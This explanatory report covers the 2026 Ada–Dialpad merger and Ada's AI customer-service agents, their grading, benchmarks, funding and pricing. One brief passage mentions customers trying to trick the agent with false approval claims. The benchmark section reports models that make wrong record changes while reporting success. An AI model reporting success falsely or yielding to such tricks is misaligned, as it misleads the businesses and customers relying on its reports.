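# The merger of Ada and Dialpad (November 2026)

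## What did Ada and Dialpad agree?

Ada is a Toronto software company whose AI agents answer customers' questions for other businesses. Dialpad, based in San Ramon, California, sells businesses software for phone calls, video meetings, messages and contact centres. In November 2026 the two companies announced that they would merge. The deal would reportedly pay Ada's owners in shares and values the company at about C$600 million. Investors valued Ada at US$1.2 billion in 2021, so its value has fallen by nearly two thirds after currency conversion.

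In customer service, an AI agent is software built on large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) that talks with customers and can also act in a company's systems. If a shopper writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the shop's refund rules, issues the refund and writes back to confirm. Older, scripted chatbots follow conversation paths that somebody wrote in advance, and might only send the shopper a link to the returns page. Mike Murchison, Ada's chief executive, and David Hariri founded the company in 2016, and it started out with chatbots. In *Ada to merge with Dialpad*, written for the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, Scott (2026) recounts how Ada has since turned to language models and AI agents, laying off staff along the way. Ada advertises results at more than 350 businesses and shows the logos of Pinterest, Barnes & Noble and the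 airline Cebu Pacific, among others.

A contact centre is the staff and software with which a business handles customers' calls, chats and emails. When a storm grounds an airline's flights, for example, the software queues the calls and shows staff each caller's booking. Dialpad, founded in 2011, makes this software. It also sells tools for sales teams, and now describes its products as one platform for "voice, video, messaging, contact center, and agentic AI". The two companies already overlapped in AI agents, because Dialpad had opened its own AI agent platform to selected customers about a year before the merger (Dialpad, 2025).

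### The announcement

*The Globe and Mail*, a Toronto daily, broke the news on Tuesday 3 November 2026. Ada confirmed it the next day in a blog post and a post on X, writing that it was combining with Dialpad "to create a new leader in agentic customer communications". Dialpad issued its own release the same day and, in the headline listed on its *News & Press* page, promised an "agentic operating system for customer work".

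"Agentic" is the industry's adjective for anything that AI agents do. "Customer communications" is broader than the customer service Ada has mostly sold, since it can include sales calls as well as complaints. Ada called itself a "customer experience company" in the standard description in its *Press releases*, written before the deal. On the home page that went up after the announcement, it calls itself a "customer communications company", built to bring people and AI agents together. Dialpad probably uses "operating system" to mean a single product from which a business would run both its human staff and its AI agents; neither company makes an operating system like Windows.

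None of this commits either company to much. Murchison was slightly more specific when he said, in Scott's paraphrase, that joining forces would speed up the companies' joint product roadmap, their schedule for building and releasing new features. That doesn't settle which of the two AI agent products customers will end up using.

An early reaction came from Allen Lau, who backed Ada through his venture capital firm, Two Small Fish Ventures, and co-founded the storytelling site Wattpad, one of Ada's first customers. Lau congratulated the team on having "built something of tremendous value" and added that building a startup "is never a straight line". He has a stake in the outcome, so his praise is weak evidence about the deal. His comment about startups is consistent with a price well below Ada's 2021 valuation.

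### The reported terms

*The Globe and Mail* reported that Ada's owners receive shares and that the deal values Ada at about C$600 million. These are the only financial terms that have come out, and the newspaper is the only source for them. BetaKit repeated the terms, crediting the newspaper, and asked both companies about them. Its article says Ada confirmed the merger and its aim, but contains no reply from either company about the terms.

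The C$600 million figure is a valuation, which is the value of a whole company implied by the price of its shares in a funding round or deal. For example, Ada raised US$130 million in 2021 at a valuation of US$1.2 billion, according to *Chatbot Provider Ada Becomes the Latest Canadian Unicorn*, a note from the Canadian law firm Goodmans. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about 11 percent of the company, and the US$1.2 billion comes from applying the price they paid per share to all of its shares.

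In an all-share merger, the owners of one company receive shares of the combined company instead of cash. Suppose a bakery worth C$2 million merges with a café chain worth C$6 million. The bakery's owners exchange their shares for a quarter of the combined business. On paper they still have C$2 million, but they can't spend it until somebody buys their new shares.

For Ada's owners this is a real limitation, because Dialpad is a private company. Shares in a listed company have a market price every trading day. Dialpad's do not, so the two sides had to settle on a value for Dialpad as well as one for Ada. Call Ada's value A and Dialpad's value D. If the deal involves no cash and nobody adjusts for debts or expected savings, Ada's owners should receive this fraction of the combined company:

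A / (A + D)

If A is C$600 million and Dialpad is worth C$1.2 billion, Ada's owners would get a third of the combined company. They would get a quarter if Dialpad is worth C$1.8 billion, and a fifth if it is worth C$2.4 billion. These values for Dialpad are illustrations, not estimates. BetaKit's account gives neither D nor the ownership split, but under these assumptions either one can be calculated from the other.

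A price in shares is less firm than a price in cash, because doubling both A and D in the formula leaves the fraction unchanged. Two private companies can therefore agree on inflated valuations for each other without changing how ownership is split, whereas a cash buyer has to pay for any increase in the price. There is no evidence that Ada and Dialpad did this. But the C$600 million value of the stake depends on the negotiators' assumptions, and the stake could turn out to be worth much less. If they valued Dialpad at C$1.8 billion, for example, Ada's owners would have received a quarter of the combined company. If a later buyer valued Dialpad's business at only C$900 million and Ada's still at C$600 million, the whole company would sell for C$1.5 billion and the quarter would be worth C$375 million. The negotiators could also have valued the businesses too low, in which case the stake would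 be worth more than C$600 million.

### Recurring revenue and retention

Whether C$600 million is a high or low price for Ada depends largely on how much its customers pay and whether they keep paying. Subscription software companies have a standard measure for each.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscription contracts in force at a given date. A contract for US$10,000 a month adds US$120,000 to ARR. In October 2024 Dialpad announced that its ARR had passed US$300 million.

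ARR is easy to confuse with revenue. If that customer's contract starts on 1 December, ARR rises by the full US$120,000 at once, but the company earns only US$10,000 from it before the year ends. A fast-growing company's ARR therefore tends to exceed its revenue for the past twelve months, which makes a valuation look cheaper as a multiple of ARR than as a multiple of revenue. In March 2026 Ada (2026) reported that its revenue had grown by more than 100 percent in a year, but without a starting figure, that growth rate isn't enough to judge the price. Revenue doubles whether it rises from US$5 million to US$10 million or from US$50 million to US$100 million.

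Net revenue retention (NRR) is what last year's customers pay now, as a percentage of what they paid then. If a company's ten customers paid a total of US$1 million last year, and one leaves while the other nine expand their contracts to a total of US$1.15 million, its NRR is 115 percent. NRR excludes customers who joined during the year, so a company can double its ARR by signing new customers and still have an NRR below 100 percent because existing ones are leaving or spending less. This matters a lot to a buyer, because revenue that has to be won again every year costs more to keep.

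### What is still open

Besides the ownership split and Dialpad's value, BetaKit's article leaves out several things that the companies' employees and customers would want to know. The companies may have disclosed some of them elsewhere.

BetaKit does not report who will lead the combined company or what it will be called. Murchison runs Ada, and Craig Walker was Dialpad's chief executive as recently as March 2026 (Dialpad, 2026). Ada's home page now carries the heading "Ada Dialpad", which may be the new name or just two logos side by side for the announcement. Dialpad has kept its own branding, under a banner about the two companies "joining forces".

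It is also unclear when the merger takes effect. Companies usually sign a merger agreement first and close the deal later, once shareholders have voted and any regulators have cleared it. Until closing, they remain separate businesses with separate owners. BetaKit gives no closing date, and Dialpad's list of releases shows nothing newer than the 4 November announcement. A cross-border merger can need clearance from competition authorities in both Canada and the United States, and Canada also reviews some foreign takeovers of its companies. BetaKit does not mention whether this merger needs any of those approvals or already has them.

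BetaKit also does not report any plans for either company's workforce. The two companies each have a finance department, a sales force and a group of engineers building AI agents, and overlap of that kind often leads to layoffs after a merger.

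## How does an Ada agent handle a request, and how often does it succeed?

When a shopper writes in a shop's web chat that her lamp arrived in pieces and she wants her money back, an Ada agent must either refund her or pass her to a human. Ada says its agents finish about half of all conversations without a human, and more than 80 percent at its most successful customers.

### A refund, step by step

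A language model first reads her message and anything she wrote earlier in the chat. According to Ada's *Agent logic*, the agent can then use the knowledge base (the shop's help articles and policies), a connection to one of the shop's business systems, or a Playbook, which is a workflow the shop's staff have set up for one kind of request. If her message is too vague, the agent asks a follow-up question. If it finds no way to help, it hands the conversation to a human.

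A shop that gets many refund requests would want a Playbook for them. Staff can write one from scratch or upload a flowchart or the written procedure that human staff already follow, and Ada's software converts the upload into steps. Each Playbook has a description of up to 512 characters that explains when to use it. According to Ada's *Configure*, the agent relies mainly on this description when it picks a Playbook, and vague descriptions lead to wrong picks. If a shop has one Playbook for "refunds" and another for "damaged items", the agent has to guess which to use when a customer wants a refund for a broken lamp.

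Ada's *Playbooks* lists six types of step, with names in capitals. In a Playbook for the lamp, they might run like this:

1. SET the reason for the refund to "damaged". The agent can take this from her first message without asking.
2. ASK for her order number and email address.
3. RUN a request to the shop's order system, which returns the item, the price and the delivery date.
4. IF the system finds no such order, GO TO step 2 and ask again.
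5. IF the refund is US$100 or less, RUN it in the payment system. ELSE, RUN a handoff to a human.
6. SEND her a message confirming the refund.

Language models handle what the steps don't specify. They extract the order number from a reply like "4471 I think, the green one", help decide which branch applies, and word the messages.

The limit in step 5 follows one of Ada's sample rules, under which only the support team can approve larger refunds. Staff can also put rules in a Playbook's general guidelines, which the agent reads throughout the conversation. One of Ada's samples is "Never offer a refund greater than the original order value." But a guideline can't trigger an action. If staff write there that large refunds go to a human, the Playbook won't transfer them unless staff also add a step that does so. A guideline also works only if a language model applies it correctly every time.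 A money limit is therefore safer as a branch in the workflow, and safer still inside the payment system.

If the customer asks halfway through a Playbook whether she has to send back the pieces, the agent pauses the Playbook, searches the help articles, answers her and usually resumes where it left off. If she asks for a human, the agent normally leaves the Playbook and doesn't return to it. But if the Playbook can itself transfer customers to a human, the agent by default acknowledges her request, continues with its questions and returns to the request later. Shops can change this setting. The default is practical because the human will need the order number anyway, but a customer who has just asked for a person may well see it as stalling.

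Other models check that each generated reply is safe, relevant and accurate before the agent sends it. A reply counts as accurate if it matches the knowledge base, so a wrong answer can pass the check if the shop's refund article is out of date. Some customers will try to get the agent to break its rules, for example by claiming that a manager has already approved a US$5,000 refund. Ada uses filters and standing instructions to guard against this and says that successful attacks are very difficult, but it gives no failure rate.

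### The Reasoning Engine

Ada calls the software that makes these choices its Reasoning Engine, which consists of several language models working together. Ada's product and technology chief, Mike Gozzo, describes a central planning agent with a set of subagents in *Ada uses GPT‑4 to deliver a new customer service standard*, an OpenAI customer story from the GPT-4o period. All of these agents ran on OpenAI's models at the time.

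The mix has changed since then. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *Ada*, a case study by one of Ada's investors, Murchison says that Ada keeps testing and replacing the models in the engine. More and more of them are small, specialised and fine-tuned, meaning that Ada has trained them further on its own data. "Frontier intelligence is often overkill for a given problem," Murchison says. Small models are usually faster and cheaper to run, and they can handle simple tasks such as recognising that a message is about a refund.

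Until early 2026, Ada ran separate systems for voice, messaging and email. That February, Ada (2026) announced a single engine for all of them, so a shop can write its refund rules once. The engine can also send a quick first reply while it works on a longer task in the background, which probably helps most on phone calls, where customers notice silences.

### How it differs from a scripted chatbot

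OpenAI's customer story compares how the older bot and the newer agent respond to a customer who has paid a bill from the wrong account. The older bot apologises and links to an article about bill payments. The newer agent helps the customer sign in, asks which account they paid from and offers to cancel the payment.

Murchison calls explaining a fix "shallow resolution" and carrying it out "deep resolution." Sometimes only deep resolution helps. For example, Dott rents out shared vehicles such as scooters, and its riders sometimes can't end a trip because the GPS has failed. A help article can't fix this, but Dott's Ada agent can send a command that closes the ride.

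The distinction between agent and script is less clear than Ada's marketing suggests, because a workflow made of IF, ELSE and GO TO is a kind of script. Ada's *Introducing Playbooks* (2025) promoted the original Playbooks on the agent's ability to interpret instructions in real time, and staff wrote those instructions as free-form text. In mid-2026 Ada moved to the step-by-step version, and it no longer gives new customers the free-form one. Ada presents the change as a gain in clarity, but it also looks like an admission that free-form instructions weren't predictable enough for jobs like refunds. The agent is still more flexible than the old bots, because people can word a request however they like, change the subject and return to the request later.

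### How often it works, by Ada's count

Ada's average resolution rate is much lower than the figures in its publicity. Ada's *What is automated resolution* (June 2026) put the average at about 52 percent across more than 350 deployments, and the best rates at 84 percent or more.

The publicity uses figures from the upper end of that range. In its March 2026 release, Ada reported that Cebu Pacific, the largest airline in the Philippines by passenger numbers, had resolved 75 percent of customer interactions without a human, across 11 languages. "Interactions" is an ambiguous unit, since the same release lists 6.4 billion interactions but fewer than 1 billion conversations. The 75 percent is still probably an ordinary resolution rate, because Ada's June guide puts its best travel customers at 77 percent. Bessemer says over 80 percent is becoming the baseline for Ada's "most engaged and fully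 adopted customers". Bessemer profits if Ada looks good, and those customers have put the most work into their agents.

That work seems to matter. Dott's rate rose from 32 to 77 percent as the company built 25 automations that connect the agent to its systems. Many businesses may struggle to do the same. In an Ada survey cited by Bessemer, 36 percent of 500 customer service leaders at large companies said their teams lacked the resources and skills to manage AI agents properly.

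Ada writes in the June guide that most large companies start at 50 to 65 percent and improve from there. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 52 percent, unless many deployments do far worse or very many are new.

According to OpenAI's customer story, Ada's previous product resolved 30 percent of conversations, and customers who moved to the new system typically reached up to 60 percent. Gozzo predicted that "100% resolution is a when, not an if". But Ada tells customers in its current documentation that 100 percent is not a realistic goal, since some people ask for a human straight away and others are off-topic or abusive.

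### What counts as resolved

Ada's success rate depends on how a language model classifies conversations as resolved or unresolved. Ada's *Resolution rate optimization* lists four conditions for a resolved conversation: the agent's help was relevant, accurate and safe, and the conversation never went to a human. A web chat ends automatically after 24 hours of inactivity, and the model then classifies it.

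Many vendors use a looser measure, containment, which is the share of conversations that never reach a human. A business can easily raise it by making its human staff hard to reach, because customers who give up count as contained. Ada found an average containment rate of 72 percent across the same deployments that averaged a 52 percent resolution rate.

Suppose 100 people write to the lamp shop and its results match those averages. The agent hands 28 of them to a human and, by Ada's test, resolves 52 conversations. Of the other 20 people, suppose 8 give up, 8 leave believing a wrong answer, and 4 type only "hi". Suppose also that 7 of the 52 come back within a week with the same problem because the refund never arrived, and that 15 customers click a button to say the chat helped. Apart from the two averages, these numbers are invented.

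| What the shop counts as a success | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The customer never reached a human | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| The conversation passed Ada's test | 52 of 100 | 52% |
| The same, leaving out the four greetings | 52 of 96 | 54% |
| The same, and the customer did not come back | 45 of 96 | 47% |
| The customer said that the chat helped | 15 of 100 | 15% |

So one agent's success rate on one day could be 72 percent or 15 percent, depending on the definition. Vendors do use definitions that differ this much. *Understand our AI KPIs*, a help page from another vendor, defines a conversation as resolved if the customer sends nothing more for 24 hours, which puts the shop at 72 percent. Workato's *AgentX Support*, the documentation for a rival product, describes a separate count of conversations that customers marked as helpful. That count is hard to inflate, but it misses every satisfied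 customer who closes the window without clicking.

Ada's test is much stricter than containment, but none of its four conditions covers whether the customer comes back. A customer who returns a few days later about the same broken lamp starts a new conversation, so if the second attempt works, one problem counts as two resolutions. The test also penalizes the agent for following the shop's rules when they require it to hand a US$400 refund to a human, because that conversation counts as not resolved.

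The grader makes mistakes too. Gozzo told OpenAI that an early version of Ada's grader agreed with a human reader 80 to 90 percent of the time. Ada now cites an error margin of 0.06 percent, but that may measure something else. Averaging over millions of conversations removes random noise but not bias. Suppose a human reader would pass 50 of 100 conversations, and the grader wrongly fails 3 of those and wrongly passes 10 of the others. The grader agrees with the human on 87 of the 100 conversations but reports a success rate of 57 percent instead of 50.

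Ada has also changed how it grades conversations. In February 2025 it began to judge accuracy against a shop's workflows and system connections as well as its help articles. Ada's *Improved AR Calculation with Additional Grounding Factors* explains that this would make fewer conversations fail. On 10 November 2026, six days after confirming the merger, Ada began rolling out another revision, which leaves out spam and bare greetings, as in the third row of the table. Ada warns customers that their rates may go up or down, so comparisons of its results before and after the merger will have to allow for the change.

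Satisfaction scores also have limits. Ada reports a 50 percent rise in them at Cebu Pacific, and Bessemer writes that customers of Ada's most engaged clients rate the AI agents above human staff. Ada's *Performance reports* defines the score as the share of positive ratings among customers who gave one, so people who leave unhappy without rating anything don't lower it. Comparing AI agents with human staff is also a little unfair to the humans, who tend to get the cases the agent couldn't handle, from customers who have already explained the problem once. The score also doesn't measure whether customers would rather have talked to a person from the start.

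### Tests outside Ada

Ada grades its own agents, so outside evidence is valuable. Researchers have built several customer service benchmarks that test the language models such agents run on. The results below don't include Ada's product.

The best-known benchmark is tau-bench, which Sierra, a competitor of Ada, launched in 2024. One language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight. The model being tested gets a set of rules and some tools, and has to resolve the request in conversation. At the end, the benchmark typically compares the database with the correct result, so the agent gets no credit for telling the customer about a refund it never made.

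The strongest models now pass most of the original tasks. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted tau-bench for Japanese and reported scores in October. In text, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 90.7 percent of the airline tasks, 84.5 percent of the retail tasks and 99.4 percent of the tasks about mobile phone faults. According to Sierra, the best model passed 67 percent of spoken versions of such tasks by April 2026, when text models passed about 85 percent.

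Yano and colleagues also found faults in the original benchmark. About a tenth of the airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the customer's instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the model had to guess. The scoring also left out attempts in which a model kept returning an empty reply. Counting those attempts as failures lowered the score of one very small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 93.3 to 28.7 percent on the airline tasks, but barely changed the scores of the strongest models.

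The Japanese results partly support Murchison's view that the biggest models are often overkill. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, scored 84.7 percent on the airline tasks, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did worse on the retail tasks. But a model can also be too small, as a version a third of that size scored only 49.3 percent.

Scores drop sharply when the model has to find the rules for itself. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests models in a fictional bank with 698 internal documents and 97 tasks. A typical task draws on about 19 documents and takes nine or ten actions. In one, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions mean the agent must cancel it. In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5 percent of tasks. Even when the models had the right documents, the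 best score was 39.7 percent, so searching was only part of the difficulty.

Newer models do better. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* later reported that GPT-5.5 scored 37.4 percent and passed 20.6 percent of tasks on all four attempts. Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3 percent, the highest of the latest results in the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. The set-ups may differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but scores have clearly risen a lot in less than a year.

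A business also needs to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and four universities, had models try 507 business tasks 20 times each. Some tasks closely resemble the broken lamp case, such as refunding part of an order without changing anything else. Claude Opus 5 scored highest overall, passing 66.5 percent of all attempts and 80.7 percent of those in retail. It passed all 20 attempts on 47.5 percent of the tasks.

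Opus 5 passed nearly half the tasks on all 20 attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same 66.5 percent chance of success, independently of the others, it would have done so on only about 0.03 percent of tasks (0.665 to the power of 20). It must therefore succeed at some kinds of task almost every time and fail at others repeatedly. This is useful to a business, which can find out which requests are difficult for the model and send those to humans. Kimi-K3, an open model, was much less predictable, passing 57.4 percent of attempts but only 17.6 percent of tasks on all 20.

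Most failures in the study began when a lookup or an action went wrong and the model didn't recover, sometimes continuing as if the step had worked. A Playbook could help here, because staff can add a branch for when the payment system returns an error. In about a tenth of failures, on average, the model made the wrong change to a record, in some cases while reporting success. A grader that mainly reads the transcript could miss such an error, but these benchmarks catch it by checking the database.

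The study is also relevant to Ada's practice of tuning smaller models. Li and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 51.7 to 60.8 percent by training it further in the same test environment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 percent. The gain may be smaller on work unlike the training tasks, but Ada has a large supply of familiar work to train on.

These benchmark scores don't translate directly into resolution rates. Ada's 52 percent covers every conversation, including simple questions about opening hours and customers who want a human immediately, while the benchmarks consist of tasks designed to be difficult. The scores still make Ada's higher figures believable. The best models pass around 90 percent of simulated airline tasks, so a well-maintained agent could plausibly resolve 75 percent of conversations at a real airline. A bank with hundreds of interlocking rules should expect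 a lower rate, at least on complicated cases.

However, simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of the customer on 165 tau-bench tasks. The models volunteered all the details at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which inflated its success rate. With GPT-5.1 as the customer, success rates on tasks of similar difficulty were off by about 17 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for GPT-4o and 8 between different groups of real people. The participants also rated each conversation on measures such as efficiency and whether they would use the agent again, and these ratings were largely unrelated to whether the agent had passed the task.

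## How did Ada grow, and how does it charge?

Before founding Ada, Mike Murchison and David Hariri ran Volley, a social network for startup founders, developers and designers that they launched in 2014. Volley struggled to grow because its users sent in more questions than the pair could answer, according to *Ada*, a profile by Ao (2024) for the investment firm Contrary. "We felt like we were rejecting customer contact," Murchison told Bessemer.

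The two then joined the support teams of seven companies to learn the job, working remotely from Toronto. About 30 percent of the questions they saw were repetitive, and they wrote software that did part of the work for them. Ao writes that they ran the first version secretly at one of the companies, but Murchison told Bessemer that all seven managers let them use it. The two founded Ada in January 2016 and named it after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician often called the first programmer. Scott describes Hariri as Ada's former chief product architect.

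### Funding and layoffs

Ada raised US$2.5 million in seed money in July 2017 and roughly US$15 million in a Series A round in December 2018, going by the dates in GetLatka's *Ada revenue, valuation & funding*, an entry in a database of software companies. The Silicon Valley investor Accel led a US$44 million Series B round in March 2020.

Just over a month later, Ada laid off 36 of its 156 employees, or 23 percent. The pandemic had sharply increased customers' questions at businesses that already used Ada's chatbots, but most other businesses were putting off buying new software. According to BetaKit's *Ada Support lays off 23 percent of staff* (2020), Ada also said it was growing too fast to qualify for the Canadian government's emergency wage subsidy.

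Business recovered quickly. Ada called 2020 a record year, and in May 2021 it raised US$130 million in a Series C round that valued it at US$1.2 billion. Ada's announcement, reprinted in RBCx's *Ada Raises $130M Series C Round at a $1.2B Valuation*, names Spark Capital as the round's leader and Tiger Global as a participant, and quotes a Spark partner saying the firm is "thrilled to lead" the round. Shen (2021), in *What does it really take to be a unicorn founder*, a *Fortune* newsletter, also named Spark. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, names Tiger Global as the leader, which is almost certainly a mistake.

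Murchison planned to spend the money on more than doubling the staff, to over 500. Ada nearly reached that size before it laid off 78 people on 20 September 2022. They made up 16 percent of the company, which implies a staff of about 490, and most worked in marketing, sales and recruitment. In a letter to employees quoted in BetaKit's *AI startup Ada cuts 16 percent of its workforce* (2022), Murchison wrote, "We grew our team assuming demand would be similar" to the previous five years. New business had slowed among smaller, digital-first brands, many of which also depended on investors' money.

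The letter also said the cuts would let Ada stop depending on outside capital. When The Logic, a Canadian business news site, asked whether Ada would now take in more cash than it spent, Murchison didn't say. A second round of layoffs followed on 1 February 2023. Ada wouldn't say how many people it laid off, but BetaKit's *Ada latest Canadian unicorn to make additional staff cuts* (2023) found more than a dozen people posting on LinkedIn that they had lost their jobs, including the chief technology officer and a vice president of engineering.

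GetLatka's entry, updated in October 2026, lists the Series C as Ada's latest round. The only later funding Sacra lists is a C$1.75 million grant in March 2025 from FedDev Ontario, a federal development agency. Unless Ada raised money without announcing it, it has operated for five and a half years on the money it had in 2021, that grant, and revenue from customers. It has started hiring again. LinkedIn showed 558 employees in November 2025, up from 378 a year earlier, though its counts can be well off. For example, it showed about 480 in February 2023, when the layoffs of the previous September should have left closer to 410.

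### The move to AI agents

Ada rebuilt its product during these same years. By January 2023 it was using GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Hemmadi (2023) reported in *Toronto's Ada launches AI customer-service phone lines* that Ada released a voice product that April, along with tools that could write replies from a business's own documents. A year later, according to Ao, Ada was selling both scripted chatbots and AI agents. According to Ada's March 2026 release, its "full platform shift" from scripted to agentic AI came two years earlier, around the spring of 2024.

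Customers probably took longer to move from the scripted bot to the generative one than the product did. One customer had evidently used both by October 2025, when they complained in an otherwise fairly positive review that one feature was harder to set up in "the generative bot" than in "the declarative bot", which must mean the scripted one.

Ada sold to small and medium-sized businesses at first, but Murchison told Bessemer that it is now "very much for the enterprise", meaning large companies. The 2022 slump probably encouraged this shift, since it was smaller brands that had stopped buying.

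### What the growth figures leave out

In March 2026, Ada reported that its revenue had more than doubled in a year and that annual recurring revenue from AI agents was up 108 percent. It also reported that customers had deployed more than 550 agents and that net revenue retention was 146 percent, which is exceptional for subscription software.

The revenue growth and the NRR together give a rough split of the growth between existing and new customers. If revenue went from 100 to 200, and the NRR covers the same customers over the same year, existing customers went from paying 100 to paying 146, and new customers paid the other 54. Nearly half of the growth would then have come from businesses that already used Ada.

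But the NRR may not cover the same customers as the revenue figure. Ada doesn't define NRR in the release, and it could leave out everyone still on a scripted chatbot. Revenue is also a full year's income, while NRR usually compares contracts at two dates.

NRR also doesn't show how many customers left. The same figure could mean that every customer stayed and paid 46 percent more, or that customers worth a fifth of the revenue left and the rest paid 83 percent more. Ada's customer count is weak evidence for the second pattern. It was "over 350" in April 2024 and is still "over 350" in Bessemer's case study. If both figures were current when published, Ada lost about as many customers as it gained, perhaps because it was replacing small customers with large ones. But the later figure may be out of date.

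The 108 percent is harder to interpret because some of it could be existing revenue that was reclassified. For example, a hypothetical company might start the year with US$50 million of ARR from scripted chatbots and US$50 million from AI agents. If customers paying US$30 million swap their chatbots for agents at the same price, and the company sells another US$24 million of agents, its ARR from agents grows by 108 percent, to US$104 million, while its total ARR grows by only 24 percent.

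Ada doesn't disclose how much of its own agentic ARR came from customers switching, but its other figures put a limit on it. Suppose total ARR doubled, as revenue did, and ARR from scripted chatbots didn't grow. Call the agents' share of ARR at the start of the year *a*. If scripted ARR stayed level, then

2.08*a* + (1 − *a*) = 2

and *a* is about 0.93. If scripted ARR shrank, *a* was higher. Either way, at most 7 percent of ARR was left to switch over, and most of the growth must have been new money.

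This argument is weakest in assuming that total ARR doubled. A company's revenue can double in a year when its ARR grows much less, if it signed most of its new contracts the year before. If Ada's total ARR grew by 60 percent, agents could have made up as little as 56 percent of it at the start of the year, and switching could explain a lot. Customers who switch may also pay more for an agent than they did for a chatbot. Ada keeps that extra revenue, but the increase raises NRR only once.

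Higher volume doesn't seem to have driven the growth. Ada counted 1.5 billion automated interactions in 2020. Its running total rose from 4.2 billion in April 2024, by Ao's figures, to 6.4 billion in March 2026, or a little over 1.1 billion a year. If Ada counted the same way throughout, it handled fewer interactions a year in that period than in 2020 and earned far more from each. That is plausible, because a scripted chatbot that sends customers through menus can record many interactions without helping them much.

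The release also claims a twelvefold rise in ARR from voice agents and "exponential growth" in the number of customers paying more than US$1 million. As with revenue growth, it gives no starting figure for either.

### How much revenue does Ada have?

No reliable figure for Ada's revenue is public. GetLatka says Ada has never published one and estimates US$70.6 million a year as of October 2024. If that estimate was right and revenue then doubled by early 2026, Ada would have been taking in about US$141 million a year.

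There are good reasons to doubt the starting point. GetLatka lists 5,000 customers for Ada, about fourteen times the number Ada advertises. It also lists 310 employees in November 2022, when the layoff announcement implies about 410. Its revenue history is hard to reconcile with a better source, the accounting firm Deloitte, which listed Ada in 2023 for revenue growth of 528 percent between 2019 and 2022. That growth means revenue multiplied by 6.28, so GetLatka's estimate of US$46.2 million for late 2022 would imply US$7.4 million for 2019. Yet GetLatka has Ada at US$17.9 million by March 2020. One figure may be a full year's revenue and the other a yearly rate based on the latest month, but GetLatka doesn't distinguish them.

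The older figures are no more certain. Ao writes that Ada reportedly made US$4 million from 100 clients in a fiscal year around 2018. The US$141 million figure is an unconfirmed estimate multiplied by a growth rate for a slightly different period, so it could easily be wrong by tens of millions of dollars.

### From resolutions to conversations

Ada has changed what it charges for at least twice. It originally charged for each conversation, according to Ao, and by October 2023 it was charging only for those its software had resolved. Murchison presented this at the time as putting customers' results ahead of short-term profit. Ada has since gone back to charging for conversations, but now sells them in advance, usually for a year and often for several. Bessemer's account starts with per-resolution pricing, probably because it is mainly about AI agents.

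Ada now charges customers separate fees for access to the platform, the number of conversations they buy, and the work of connecting the agent to their systems.

For example, suppose a retailer expects 100,000 conversations a year and a resolution rate of 75 percent. It can pay US$1.20 per resolution or buy 100,000 conversations in advance at US$0.90 each. Before other fees, both options cost US$90,000 if its forecasts are correct.

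| What happens in the year | Bill at US$1.20 per resolution | Bill at US$0.90 per conversation, bought in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 conversations, 75% resolved | US$90,000 | US$90,000 |
| 100,000 conversations, 60% resolved | US$72,000 | US$90,000 |
| 100,000 conversations, 90% resolved | US$108,000 | US$90,000 |
| 70,000 conversations, 75% resolved | US$63,000 | US$90,000 |

Under the first contract, the vendor loses income if the agent does badly. Under the second, the retailer bears that risk, and if the agent resolves 60 percent of conversations, the retailer effectively pays US$1.50 per resolution. In a quiet year it also pays for conversations it doesn't use, unless its contract lets it carry them over. In return, it keeps the whole benefit if the agent improves.

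Even with per-resolution pricing, though, the retailer bears most of the cost of a bad agent. Sacra puts the price of an AI resolution at roughly a tenth of what a human agent costs, which implies at least US$10 per conversation for a human. If the resolution rate falls from 75 to 60 percent and staff finish the extra 15,000 conversations, the retailer spends US$150,000 on them. The first contract offsets only US$18,000 of that.

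Ada makes its case for the change in *Unpacking AI agent pricing* (Lidin, 2025). Lidin, a senior director at Ada, argues that vendors define "resolved" to suit themselves, that customers have to audit transcripts to check their bills, and that a customer's costs rise as its agent gets better. The first two points are strong. A vendor that grades its own agent and charges per success earns more when it overcounts successes. Charging per conversation removes that incentive from billing, although Ada still uses its resolution rate to win customers.

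A conversation is a slightly more complicated unit than Lidin suggests, because a customer who returns with the same problem starts a new one. An agent that fails to solve the problem can therefore use up more of the conversations the shop has bought.

The argument about rising costs is weaker. *AI customer service reps are getting just as good as humans* (Hemmadi, 2025) describes how Ada's agent at Trust & Will, an online service for wills and trusts, went from resolving about 45 percent of inquiries to 70 percent. If Trust & Will was billed per resolution, its bill would have risen by about 56 percent for the same number of inquiries. But each extra resolution would have replaced a much more expensive conversation between a customer and its staff, so the company would still have saved money.

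Lidin's worked example also relies on a convenient pair of prices, US$1.50 per resolution and US$0.35 per conversation. A business starts with 500,000 conversations a year and grows by 10 percent annually, while its resolution rate rises from 25 to 75 percent. In the first year, it would pay US$187,500 under per-resolution pricing and US$175,000 under per-conversation pricing. By the third year, it would pay about US$681,000 and US$212,000 respectively. A vendor that foresaw this improvement would probably not offer the same customer both prices, since per-conversation pricing would bring in less than a third as much in the third year.

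Ada's actual prices are mostly private. Its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, offers 60,000 conversations for US$33,000 a year, or US$0.55 each. That works out to US$1.06 per resolution at Ada's average resolution rate of 52 percent, and US$0.65 at the 84 percent its best customers reach. Fin, the AI agent of Ada's competitor Intercom, costs US$0.99 per resolution, according to Stripe, which supplies Intercom's billing software. At list prices, Ada is cheaper than Fin only for customers whose agents resolve more than about 56 percent of conversations, though the two companies may count resolutions differently.

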